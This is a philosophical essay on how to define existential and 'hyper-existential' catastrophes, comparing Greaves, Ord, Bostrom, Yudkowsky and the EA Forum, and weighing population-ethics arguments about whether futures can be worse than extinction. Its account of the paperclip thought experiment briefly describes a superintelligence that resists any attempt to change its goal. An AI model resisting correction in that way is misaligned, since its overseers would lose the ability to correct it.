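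The worse a hell would be, the smaller the chance of it needed for an event to qualify. An event that threatens only extinction must make it more than 90 per cent likely, because a 90 per cent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 90. Suppose instead that an event creates a 2 per cent chance of a hell worth −5,000 and leaves a 98 per cent chance of the future worth 100. The expected value falls to 98 − 100 = −2, a slightly larger loss than certain extinction. The event is therefore an existential catastrophe on this definition, even though the hell will probably never occur. This differs greatly from the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe" and blurs the line between a catastrophe and a risk of one.

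The concept of a eucatastrophe also distinguishes hell from extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the supervolcano in their first example is clearly bad. But if life under the regime were so terrible that the remaining future was worth −100, the eruption would raise the future's value to 0. Human extinction would then be an existential eucatastrophe by their definition.

An expected value also depends on whose probabilities are used. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a commenter pointed out that bad news might count as a catastrophe. If astronomers discovered a comet that was almost certain to hit the Earth, people's estimate of the future's value would collapse that day, although the comet had been on its way all along. Another commenter drew the absurd conclusion that people should keep their expectations high by not looking into existential risks.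 One of the report's two authors replied that they had specified objective probabilities to avoid this, and suggested treating these as something like the average view of many hypothetical observers. A sceptic could not see how averaging subjective guesses would produce anything objective.

Greaves calls a similar case Secret lock-in. A dictatorship rules the world and life is grim for almost everyone, but a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and if people later learned the truth, they would only be discovering a catastrophe that had already happened.

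Whether the definition agrees depends on how one calculates *E*<sub>C</sub>. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the resistance wins and 0 if the regime lasts. On the evidence, the resistance has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so the expected value is 90. One method, conditioning, treats the discovery as evidence. Once people know that the regime is permanent, the chance of victory drops to almost nothing and the expected value to about 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which works out what would happen if people made the discovery, holding fixed whatever the discovery does not cause. If the resistance was going to win, it still wins, and the supposed proof that the regime is permanent is misleading. The expected value stays at 90, so the discovery is not an existential catastrophe. Philosophers use the same method in Newcomb's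 problem, a puzzle about choices that are evidence of a good outcome but do not cause it.

This leaves a difficulty with past events. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship began that year, the evidence in 2023 already includes it, and supposing that it happened changes nothing. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence available just before it. Another solution is to use objective chances, like those in theories of politics or human behaviour. President Kennedy meant such a chance when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chance that a secretly permanent regime will fall is low whether or not anyone knows it. But chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels, and this approach requires choosing one. Greaves leans towards evidence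 and imaging because they avoid that complication.

### Potential lost

Most writers on existential risk still define it by potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He does not mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord deliberately left vague how much potential must be lost, and chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines that potential. He did say that in any existential catastrophe "very little remains". Convergence Analysis would make this explicit by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential.

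Ord's definition covers a permanent hell, but also futures that their inhabitants would choose, such as his example of a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion. He compares such failures to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's prospects. The ordinary sense of "destruction" makes it hard to rank the worst outcomes, because nobody can destroy more than all of something, so extinction and the worst imaginable hell both count as total destruction.

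Greaves considers three precise definitions of "potential". The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. Potential in this sense might never fall, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after an extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. A more realistic problem is a dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, so by this definition humanity has lost no potential, although it has lost nearly all its prospects.

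The measure has a further problem when the dictatorship is a hell that its victims can escape only by dying. If they could all die tomorrow, the best future still open to them is about as good as extinction. The measure would therefore assign this hell the same potential as an actual extinction, even if the hell was almost certain to last a billion years.

Another reading, which Ord considered, defines potential as the value one would expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophic because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. For example, a tyrant who tortures the whole world could stop tomorrow. Because this definition assumes he would stop, it implies that humanity still has excellent potential under his rule, and so it excludes one of the clearest cases of a hellish existential catastrophe.

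The remaining option is to define potential as expected value, without assuming good behaviour. Greaves concludes that the two definitions are then theoretically equivalent and that it is less confusing to speak of expected value directly. Defining potential this way also solves the problem of total destruction, but it departs from ordinary English, since potential can be negative and humanity can lose 200 per cent of it.

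Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She measures the fraction against immediate and painless extinction, and uses evidential probabilities with counterfactual imaging. She requires the loss to be permanent in order to exclude a case she calls Short-lived astronomical suffering. In this case, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in the twenty-first century, more than the number expected to live from 2200 onwards, and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and everything returns to normal after 2200.

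If there are enough victims, the expected loss is as large as in an extinction. Greaves thinks it may still be useful to exclude the case, because it is unrealistic and the catastrophes that worry people in practice reduce welfare across the whole future. But even if the sadist created a thousand times as many victims, the event would not be an existential catastrophe, because the future from 2200 onwards would be as good as before. A definition meant to pick out the worst possible events would then leave out one far worse than extinction. Greaves presents the word "permanent" as an optional way of focusing attention, and someone who accepts the rest of her account could drop it.

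### When extinction would be a gain

Greaves acknowledges that the benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Some people reject that assumption because of how humans treat other species, and others because they expect the future to contain too much suffering.

Suppose they are right, and the expected value of the future is −50. Extinction would raise it to 0. With *α* at 90 per cent, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes 0.9 × (−50 − 0) = −45. Extinction gives −50 on the left, which is less than −45, so it correctly no longer counts as an existential catastrophe. But the formula gives absurd results for other events. An event that makes no difference gives 0, which is greater than −45, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe. So does an event that improves the future from −50 to −10, since it gives −40, which is also greater than −45. Greaves did not intend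 the formula for futures with negative expected value.

The definition has a problem even when the expected value of the future is positive. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 101 or −99, which gives an expected value of 1. An event that lowers the chance of the good future by half a percentage point reduces the expected value to 0. Because the event eliminates all of the expected value, it counts as an existential catastrophe, although the prospects have hardly changed. A person who thinks heaven and hell are about equally likely would have to call very small shifts in the odds existential catastrophes.

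The future can also have negative expected value even if it will probably go well. Forethought considers a moral view on which goodness has an upper limit but badness has no lower limit. On this view, a happy solar system is already close to the best possible outcome. Roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach, and if a civilisation devoted all of them to suffering, the result would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that outcome would then make extinction better in expectation than survival. Forethought treats this as a difficulty for the view, but anyone who holds the view cannot use extinction as the benchmark.

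Greaves admits that the definition would then need a different benchmark. She leaves open what it should be, since the answer depends on why extinction is not so bad. In her example, the reason is the harm people do to animals, and the benchmark could be the value of human lives considered on their own. Suppose those lives are worth 100 and the harm to animals is worth −150, which again makes the future worth −50. To qualify, an event would now have to lower the future's value by more than 90, which is 90 per cent of the benchmark. Extinction would not qualify, because it would raise the total from −50 to 0, but a hell that lowered the total to −200 would qualify, because the loss would be 150.

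This benchmark does not work for someone who thinks the suffering in human lives outweighs the happiness, because they would also assign those lives negative value, and the inequality would fail in the same way. Yet Greaves expects even people who do not think extinction would be a great loss to want some concept of existential catastrophe, and she expects that many of them would apply it to a totalitarian takeover of the world.

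## What hyper-existential catastrophe means

Bostrom left space on his charts for outcomes worse than extinction several years before he named them. He mentioned the name in passing in a 2014 talk and didn't define it. Later writers did, but their definitions differ on which futures qualify.

### Hellish severity and the 2014 talk

The most severe category in Bostrom's 2002 grid of risks was "terminal". In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) redrew the grid with "Hellish" in brackets beyond the last column. They explained that many theories of value allow for states worse than death or non-existence, such as permanent and extreme forms of slavery or mind control.

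In 2013, Bostrom kept the bracketed label, which now came after "crushing", and moved the explanation to his sixth endnote. There he attributed the idea to "some" theories of value instead of "many", described the states as "much worse" than death, and used a horrible incurable disease as his new example.

The two sets of examples suggest different ideas of what makes a life hellish. A patient with an agonising disease suffers, but someone under permanent mind control might feel content. Anyone who thinks this contented person would be better off dead must care about something besides suffering, such as freedom. A utilitarian who counts only how a life feels would say the person's life was worth living.

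"Hellish" also describes only how badly a risk affects each victim. A disease that ruins one person's life is a hellish risk of personal scope. A catastrophe for humanity must combine hellish severity with what Bostrom called pan-generational scope, which means affecting all or almost all future generations. He had already included that combination in existential risk, which he defined as having "at least" crushing severity.

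The name came a year later, when Bostrom (2014) mentioned a "hyper existential catastrophe like some hell scenario" in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. His slides show the chart, with "(hellish)" at its edge, just before the maxipok rule, and he raised the hell scenario as a case in which that rule might give the wrong answer. He described the outcome as not just an existential catastrophe but a hyper-existential one, which suggests that he thought of it as a worse kind of existential catastrophe, not a separate class.

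### Worse than paperclips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, gave the idea an explicit threshold in 2017. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, he defines a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death", meaning any artificial general intelligence whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wanted designers to keep their systems far from any design that could produce such an outcome.

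The paperclips come from an older thought experiment in Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which well-meaning programmers mistakenly build a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the goal as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This formula doesn't refer to people, so the machine would have a reason to spare or torture them only if that produced more paperclips. According to LessWrong's entry *paperclip maximizer*, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and paperclips carry little emotional charge.

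A universe of paperclips stands for a future in which everybody is dead and nothing of value has replaced them. This resembles the extinction baseline, but human extinction alone leaves other animals alive. The paperclip machine would destroy them along with everything else, and might reach other inhabited planets.

Whether this makes the paperclip universe worse than extinction depends on how good the destroyed animals' lives were. Suppose extinction is worth zero and the animals' lives were good on balance, worth 10. The paperclip universe is then worth −10. A future worth −5 is worse than extinction but not hyperexistential in Yudkowsky's sense, because it is better than the paperclip universe. If the animals' lives were mostly miserable and worth −10, ending them makes the paperclip universe worth 10. A future worth 5 would then be hyperexistential, even though it was better than extinction.

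Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* also disagreed about the comparison. One preferred the paperclips to an empty universe because they would show that humans had once existed, but admitted that this might be an aesthetic choice about a universe nobody would see. Another would give up a world of trilobites for the paperclips, but not a world of australopithecines, early relatives of humans. One participant also suggested that the machine might create other intelligent beings for scientific research while pursuing its goal, and that if it treated them badly, the paperclip universe might itself be a hell.

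Yudkowsky presumably did not intend these complications, and his threshold is clear enough if "paperclips" means that nobody is left and nobody suffers. But his definition, read strictly, covers only outcomes caused by an artificial general intelligence. It would exclude a human tyranny that tortured everyone forever without one, even though this difference would not matter to the victims.

### Below zero by an astronomical amount

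EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* uses a stricter definition, under which the catastrophe must both destroy humanity's long-term potential and create "negative value on an astronomical scale". The entry gives "hyperexistential catastrophe" as another name and cites Bostrom's talk and Yudkowsky's entry as sources for it. Over the years, contributors have changed the spelling and the references but not the definition.

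"Negative value" here has to mean value below zero, not merely the loss of something good. Bostrom thought that an early extinction might prevent 10<sup>52</sup> happy lives, an astronomical loss. If such a loss counted as negative value, every early extinction would be hellish, and hyper-existential catastrophe would not be a distinct category.

The Forum gives no figure for "astronomical". One natural reading is more suffering than an ordinary human population on Earth could experience, an amount that only a spacefaring or computer-based civilisation could produce. Yudkowsky's threshold doesn't require that scale. One of his examples is *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, Harlan Ellison's short story about a computer that has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Their fate is worse than death, and the outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone, but the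 suffering of five people is not astronomical.

### Four cases

The table below shows the differences in specific futures, assuming that a paperclip universe is equal to extinction and that humanity dies out at the end of the first two cases.

| Case | Much worse than death for the victims (Bostrom) | Worse than paperclips (Arbital) | Astronomically below zero (EA Forum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of torment, then extinction | Yes, for people alive now | Yes | No |
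| A miserable tyranny on one planet for ten thousand years | Depends on the misery | Yes | No |
| A galactic civilisation slightly below zero | No, if each life is only slightly bad | Yes | Yes, if the small harms add up |
| A galactic civilisation devoted to torture | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, everyone now alive suffers agony for a year and then dies, which makes about eight billion person-years of torment. Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives on Earth, at a century each, comes to 10<sup>18</sup> person-years. Even if a year of torment cancelled out a thousand good years, the torment would cancel out less than a hundred-thousandth of that future, and a far smaller fraction of a future in space.

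Yudkowsky's threshold includes this case because it counts anything even slightly worse than a quick death for everyone. In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) judges the process of dying out by its suffering, consent and legitimacy, among other things. Four of Akova's ten scenarios involve great suffering: an accident with AI, a war between democracies, an asteroid that people see coming, and a botched programme of voluntary sterilisation. Each would be somewhat worse than a quick and painless end. If that were enough, nearly every extinction that people worry about would be hyper-existential, and the term would no longer be reserved for hells.

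The second case contains far more suffering. If the tyranny rules eight billion people at a time, its ten thousand years amount to 80 trillion person-years. That equals a trillion lives of eighty years, more than the number of people who have ever lived. The Forum's definition still excludes this case, because the suffering is small compared with what a galactic civilisation could contain.

If the regime falls after ten thousand years and humanity then flourishes for a billion years, the whole future may be much better than extinction, and neither Yudkowsky's definition nor the Forum's applies. Bostrom's chart would then class the tyranny as trans-generational in scope, since it affects many generations but not almost all of them. Torres complained that the 2008 chart measured scope partly in space and partly in time. The tyranny illustrates the problem, because it is confined to one planet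 but lasts for hundreds of generations.

The third case reverses the first. Suppose a galaxy contains 10<sup>30</sup> lives over its history, each slightly worse than nothing, by a thousandth of the amount by which a good life is better than nothing. Nobody is in agony, and many of the inhabitants might feel indifferent about existing. But their total welfare is as far below zero as that of 10<sup>27</sup> good lives is above it. By the same arithmetic, a trillion lives under the tyranny, each a thousand times as bad as a good life is good, are together only as bad as 10<sup>15</sup> good lives are good. The galaxy comes out a trillion times worse than the tyranny, which many people will take as a reason to distrust the arithmetic.

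A galaxy could also end up slightly below zero if half of its inhabitants lived in bliss and the other half in agony that just outweighed the bliss. The suffering would be astronomical, and each victim's life would be hellish in Bostrom's sense. Whether the Forum's definition includes this galaxy depends on whether "negative value" means the suffering alone or the suffering minus the happiness, which the entry doesn't specify.

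Of the four cases, only the torture galaxy clearly meets every standard. Bostrom's standard measures how bad each life is, while the Forum's measures the total badness, so an outcome can meet either one without meeting the other. The year of torment is severe for each person but comparatively small in total, whereas the dull galaxy is only mildly bad for each person but enormous in total.

### Victims, permanence and lost potential

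The victims of a hyper-existential catastrophe need not be human. Bostrom and Cirkovic measured a risk's scope by the number of people and "other morally relevant beings" affected. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom said that insects might be sentient. He also said that processes inside a machine intelligence, such as reinforcement learning algorithms (which learn from rewards), might have moral status. There could be so many of these processes that their welfare mattered more than everyone else's.

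Suppose people live happily on Earth for a billion years while their computers run 10<sup>25</sup> such processes in agony. If humanity's potential consists only of good lives for humans, humanity has lost nothing, and the Forum's definition does not apply. If it means a good future for everyone humanity's choices affect, humanity has squandered it. The second reading fits Bostrom better. He used "humanity" broadly because he saw no reason to think that what people have reason to value is limited to one biological species.

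Permanence is harder to interpret, because it can refer to the suffering or to the loss of a good future. In the year of torment, the suffering ends but the loss is permanent. In Greaves's sadist case, the victims are all dead by 2200 and humanity's potential after that date is intact. If the victims' lives are worth −100,000 and the future after 2200 is worth 100, the whole outcome is worth −99,900, which is far worse than paperclips. The sadist's crime is therefore hyper-existential by Yudkowsky's test but not by the Forum's.

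This also means that the worst outcomes need not be existential catastrophes. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". As a second example, suppose humanity has lived under such a regime for a thousand years, in lives barely worth living, when a new ruler begins to torture everyone. The change of ruler alone is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity had no potential left to destroy. One can still describe the whole sequence, from the first regime onwards, as a single existential catastrophe whose outcome turned out to be much worse than it had looked.

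### A working definition

A hyper-existential catastrophe is most usefully defined as **an existential catastrophe whose outcome is much worse than extinction.** This definition keeps Bostrom's suggestion that hells are a kind of existential catastrophe and takes the comparison with extinction from Yudkowsky. "Outcome" covers everything that happens to any sentient being once the catastrophe begins, including the process of dying out. "Extinction" means the extinction baseline, with no paperclips.

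The drawback of this definition is that it excludes Greaves's sadist. A broader term, "outcome worse than extinction", covers both permanent and temporary cases. Distinguishing them is useful because humanity can recover from a temporary horror.

The word "much" excludes ordinary painful extinctions. One possible test is whether the outcome is far worse than the most painful way humanity might plausibly die out. A ten-year famine that killed eight billion people would involve at most 80 billion person-years of hunger. The year of torment involves a tenth as many person-years, but of something much worse than hunger, so it is a borderline case. The tyranny involves a thousand times as many person-years as the famine, and qualifies if humanity never recovers. The torture galaxy also qualifies, as does the dull galaxy for anyone who accepts that small harms add up without limit.

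A much wider margin, based on the lost good future, would require a hell to be as far below extinction as a flourishing galaxy would be above it. The ten-thousand-year tyranny would then not qualify, because a trillion miserable lives are few by galactic standards. This seems too strict, since a person might reasonably prefer extinction to the tyranny, and the separate term is meant to mark outcomes for which that preference makes sense. The wider margin would also be useless to people who see no great value in creating happy lives, because for them a flourishing galaxy is not much better than extinction.

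Even the narrower margin excludes Yudkowsky's example from Ellison. If the computer tortured its five victims for a century, they would suffer for 500 person-years in total, which is very little compared with a famine that kills billions. Someone who thinks that no amount of hunger can be as bad as torture will want to include the story, and the word "much" allows this.

The definition refers to what actually happens, unlike Greaves's, which refers to expected value. An event that only creates a small chance of hell is therefore a hyper-existential risk. The catastrophe is the hell itself, although people living through it might not be able to tell whether it was permanent.

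A larger uncertainty is how to weigh suffering against happiness. Suppose each half of the galaxy divided between bliss and agony contains 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> lives. If one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering, the two halves nearly cancel out and the galaxy is about as good as extinction. If it takes ten units of happiness, the same galaxy is as bad as 4.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> blissful lives would be good, which makes it one of the worst hyper-existential catastrophes imaginable.

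## Whether an outcome can be worse than extinction

The term "hyper-existential catastrophe" is useful only if some outcomes really are worse than extinction. Most people would grant this at once for a galaxy of torture chambers, but not for the galaxy divided between bliss and agony. The argument that such outcomes are possible has four premises:

1. Some lives are worse than no life.
2. The badness of many such lives adds up.
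3. In some possible futures, the good does not make up for it.
4. Nothing else about survival, such as continuity, achievement or the hope of recovery, tips the balance back.

If all four are true, some possible futures are worse than extinction. This conclusion is only about how good or bad outcomes are, so someone could accept it and still think it wrong to kill anybody, let alone everybody, to prevent such a future.

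### Lives that are worse than no life

Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, a lung and intensive-care doctor, and her colleagues asked 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania to rate a series of conditions on a five-point scale from "much better than death" to "worse than death". According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, all the patients were 60 or older and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 68.9 per cent rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death. 67.2 per cent gave that rating to needing a breathing tube to stay alive, and 53.9 per cent gave it to needing round-the-clock care. More than 70 per cent rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death.

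These percentages overstate how many patients would rather die, because they include those who rated a condition as exactly equal to death. One of the researchers gives further reasons for caution in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, an article from CHIBE, a health economics centre at the same university. Each question named a single impairment, which encourages people to forget everything else in their lives. Most of the patients did not have the conditions they rated, and people often adapt to things they expected to find intolerable.

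Healthy people give similar answers about more extreme conditions. *How is the most severe health state being valued* reports how two samples of the general population of Singapore, each of just over a thousand people, rated health states from two standard questionnaires. In one sample 67 per cent rated the most severe state as worse than being dead, and in the other 74 per cent did. The average score for that state was more than 20 points below the scores for states that were only one level better on one dimension. Such a large drop for a small difference suggests that people were reacting partly to the idea of having the worst of everything.

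None of these people rated a whole life. Someone who would rather die than spend a last year on a ventilator may have had eighty good years before it, and so a life well worth living. Some of the reasons people give are also not about their own welfare. In a study of 29 seriously ill older adults, discussed on the SAGE Palliative Medicine podcast (2022), the most common features of a state worse than death were being unable to keep up human connections and being a burden to loved ones, which is partly bad for the loved ones.

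The ratings do show that ordinary people can make sense of a condition worse than death, and that many think real illnesses can be that bad. Extending this judgment to a whole life requires imagining the worst condition lasting from birth to death, with no chance to adapt. Parfit's victims, who suffer great agony for fifty years, come close to this. The premise claims only that some lives are worse than none, so one convincing example is enough.

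A few philosophers go much further. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the suffering in a life counts against it while its pleasures are no advantage over never existing. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a counterexample. Benatar grants that a life with two periods, each at a welfare level of 1 and without suffering, is no worse than never existing. A life with a blissful first period at 5 and a mildly painful second one at −1 seems better than the first life, so it can't be worse than never existing, even though it contains suffering.

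It is much harder to say which actual lives are worse than no life at all. Mogensen describes a dispute about broiler chickens, of which the United States produced nearly nine billion in 2007. One writer calls their lives the most wretched of any farm animal's. Two others point out that the birds have plenty of food and water, litter to scratch in and a death rate before slaughter of only 5 per cent, and conclude that broiler farms do not cause suffering on a large scale. If people can study a living bird and disagree about whether its life is worth living, they will probably do no better with the minds of a distant future. This leaves doubt about whether many possible futures would be worse than extinction, but little doubt about hellish ones.

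### Adding up the badness

Parfit used his two hells to argue that more victims make an outcome worse, without limit. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book, Adams (1989) shares Parfit's judgment about the hells but not the general rule Parfit draws from it.

The disagreement is over another of Parfit's cases. Many billions of people live on several planets, and nearly all of them have much better lives than even fortunate people have today. Through bad luck, one in ten billion suffers so much that their life is not worth living. If extra suffering always counts, but extra happiness stops counting once there is enough of it, then a large enough population with the same proportions would be worse than no population at all. Parfit found that absurd and concluded that there can be no upper limit on the value of happiness.

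Adams prefers to keep the limit on happiness and add a matching exception for suffering. He suggests that where the average level of welfare and its distribution are "not too bad", adding more people in the same proportions doesn't make the outcome worse. This exception covers a flourishing civilisation with a few unlucky members, but not Parfit's two hells, where the average is obviously too bad and each extra victim still makes the outcome worse.

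It is less clear how mild misery adds up in comparison with agony. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) discusses the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that a large enough population of lives that are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony, however terrible. The dull galaxy, with its 10<sup>30</sup> slightly bad lives, is an example. Many people reject this conclusion, and rejecting it has a surprising consequence for how much suffering happiness can outweigh. They can still accept that agony adds to agony, which is all the argument about hells requires.

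### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

On the total view, a future's value is its total happiness minus its total suffering. Other views first multiply the suffering by an exchange rate, the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Suppose a future contains 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering. If extinction has a value of zero and the exchange rate is *r*, that future is worth 10 − 4*r*.

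| Exchange rate | Calculation | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 | +6 |
| 2.5 | 10 − 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 − 12 | −2 |

Suppose each unit of happiness equals the happiness in 10<sup>30</sup> good lives, and the best future humanity could have had contains the same 10 units of happiness without the 4 units of suffering. At an exchange rate of 1, this future achieves 60 per cent of what was possible, which Bostrom could fairly call a success. At a rate of 3, it is as far below extinction as 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> good lives would be above it, and if nobody can change its course, it is a hyper-existential catastrophe. People who agree about every event in this future could therefore still disagree about whether it was a triumph or one of the worst things that could have happened.

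They might also disagree less than they think, because neither happiness nor suffering has a natural unit. Ord's essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) classifies views with an exchange rate above 1 as "weak" negative utilitarianism. He notes that some people with similar intuitions accept that happiness and suffering are symmetrical in theory. Such a person might still believe that agony is far more intense than any joy, and that an accurate count would have found 12 units of suffering instead of 4, making the future worth −2 even at an exchange rate of 1.

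Exchange rates of this size make little difference when the happy vastly outnumber the miserable. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, asks whether extremely happy lives for 10<sup>32</sup> people could justify lives full of extreme suffering for 10<sup>24</sup> others, and calls this the "astronomical atrocity problem". The victims would outnumber all the humans who have lived so far by trillions to one, but they would be only about one in a hundred million of the civilisation's people. If each victim's life is as bad as a happy life is good, the civilisation is better than extinction at any exchange rate below 10<sup>8</sup>. If each is a thousand times as bad, extinction is preferable only when the rate exceeds 100,000.

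Vinding thinks people approve of such futures too quickly. They notice that happiness can make up for mildly unpleasant experiences in their own lives, and infer that enough of it could make up for someone else's torture. They overlook the differences between mild and extreme suffering, and between compensating the person who suffers and benefiting someone else. They also overlook the possibility that happiness has diminishing returns while suffering does not, and that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some threshold. If that threshold were the lifelong agony of 10<sup>20</sup> people, for instance, the suffering in Vinding's civilisation would far exceed it.

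A defender of the total view can reply with Parfit's case, in which a single planet has ten billion people, all very happy except for a hundred who suffer terribly. If that planet is better than an empty one, then two such planets are better than two empty ones, and so are 10<sup>22</sup> of them. Together those planets hold 10<sup>32</sup> people, of whom 10<sup>24</sup> suffer, as in Vinding's civilisation. Anyone who thinks that civilisation is worse than nothing must either say the same of the single planet or explain how copying something good can produce something bad. The Earth today surely has more than a hundred people in extreme suffering and far fewer than ten billion very happy ones, so anyone who thinks the single planet is worse than an empty one must think the same of the Earth.

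The copying step assumes that the value of one planet doesn't depend on what happens on the others, a principle that Mogensen finds extremely compelling. Vinding would probably condemn even the single planet, since he holds that extreme suffering has incomparable moral importance. The reply is still a good one against people who are happy with the Earth but appalled by the number 10<sup>24</sup>, because their judgment changes with the size of the number, and on the total view it shouldn't.

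But there is also an argument for Vinding's side that relies on fairly ordinary intuitions. Mogensen sets it out without endorsing it:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. This denies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.
- It follows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. If one were no worse than a thousand of them, two would be no worse than two thousand, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the starting point.
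- However many good lives a population contains, enough lives that are almost worth living would outweigh them.
- Therefore one tortured life outweighs any number of good lives.

A supporter of the total view can reject the starting point and accept that the dull galaxy is worse than ten billion people in agony, or can hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad ones could outweigh them. Both positions are hard to accept, but so is the conclusion they avoid. A low threshold for torture might mean that one broken hip outweighs all the happiness in history, while a high one justifies allowing any number of cases just below it to prevent a single case above it.

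People sometimes defend the conclusion with Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Many readers side with the citizens who leave, even though leaving does nothing for the child. Mogensen suspects that these readers are responding to the wrong the city does by using the child for its own benefit, and not to how bad the outcome is overall. If the child lived in a distant country and contributed nothing to the city's happiness, but rescuing the child would destroy the city, Mogensen no longer finds it obvious that the city should be destroyed.

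Many supporters of person-affecting views accept an asymmetry on which creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen shows that this doesn't automatically make any future with one miserable life worse than extinction, even though creating happy lives doesn't make the world better. The example starts with one person at a welfare level of 5. Adding two people at 1 each doesn't make the world worse, according to the asymmetry. Changing the two added lives from 1 and 1 to −1 and 5 lowers one person's welfare by 2 and raises the other's by 4, which is plausibly an improvement. The final world therefore isn't worse than the original one, although it contains a life that is not worth living.

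So happy lives can cancel out some of the badness of miserable ones, even if creating them is not good in itself. Happy lives can also cancel out good things, which makes it hard for anyone who accepts the asymmetry to argue that survival is better than extinction. In Theron Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, suffering gives people a reason that can require them not to create a life, while happiness can only make creating one permissible. It may then be permissible to bring about the future with 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, but its happiness can't make doing so a duty.

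On some views, extinction can be better than a future in which nobody has a bad life. Critical-level utilitarianism counts the value of each life as its welfare minus a fixed positive level. If that level is 5, a trillion people at level 3 have a total value of −2 trillion, although every one of them is glad to be alive. Supporters of the view can therefore hold that some futures are worse than extinction without holding that some lives are worse than none. Mogensen notes that one attraction of the view is that it avoids ranking an enormous population of barely good lives above a smaller one of excellent lives.

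### Reasons to survive besides happiness

So far the argument has counted only welfare, which Adams thinks is the wrong way to judge the human future. He would start instead from a commitment to the shared human project, an idea that Bostrom quoted with some sympathy, and he holds that people owe this project some loyalty. The project includes cultural traditions, the search for knowledge, the arts, people's hopes for their grandchildren, and the aspiration to a more just and peaceful society. How humanity gets from one stage to the next also matters, just as the shape of a person's life matters beyond its separate moments.

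That loyalty could make a moderately bad future preferable to extinction. Under a harsh regime, for example, the average life might be slightly worse than no life at all, but people might still teach their children the old songs and work on unsolved problems in mathematics. On the total view this future is worse than extinction, but a follower of Adams could reasonably prefer it because much of the project continues. If the inhabitants of a permanent hell are in constant agony, however, they cannot do science, make art or hope for anything better for their grandchildren. The project has then failed as completely as if everyone had died, even though the species survives.

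Other reasons for keeping humanity going face the same difficulty. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that an early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. A hellish future would leave most of it unfinished too. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong earlier generations by making their sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. But those generations sacrificed for the good of posterity, and someone who died to give their descendants a better life would hardly consider the sacrifice worthwhile if those descendants were being tortured.

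One might value humanity for itself, as conservationists value an old forest, whatever good or harm it produces. The philosopher Johann Frick defends a view like this, based on humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Mogensen doubts that it could make a future with a great excess of suffering better than extinction. Frick's argument draws on the conservatism of G. A. Cohen, who meant to protect things that are valuable on the whole and explicitly excluded unjust institutions, even those with some valuable features. A humanity that mostly produced misery would therefore be a poor candidate for protection.

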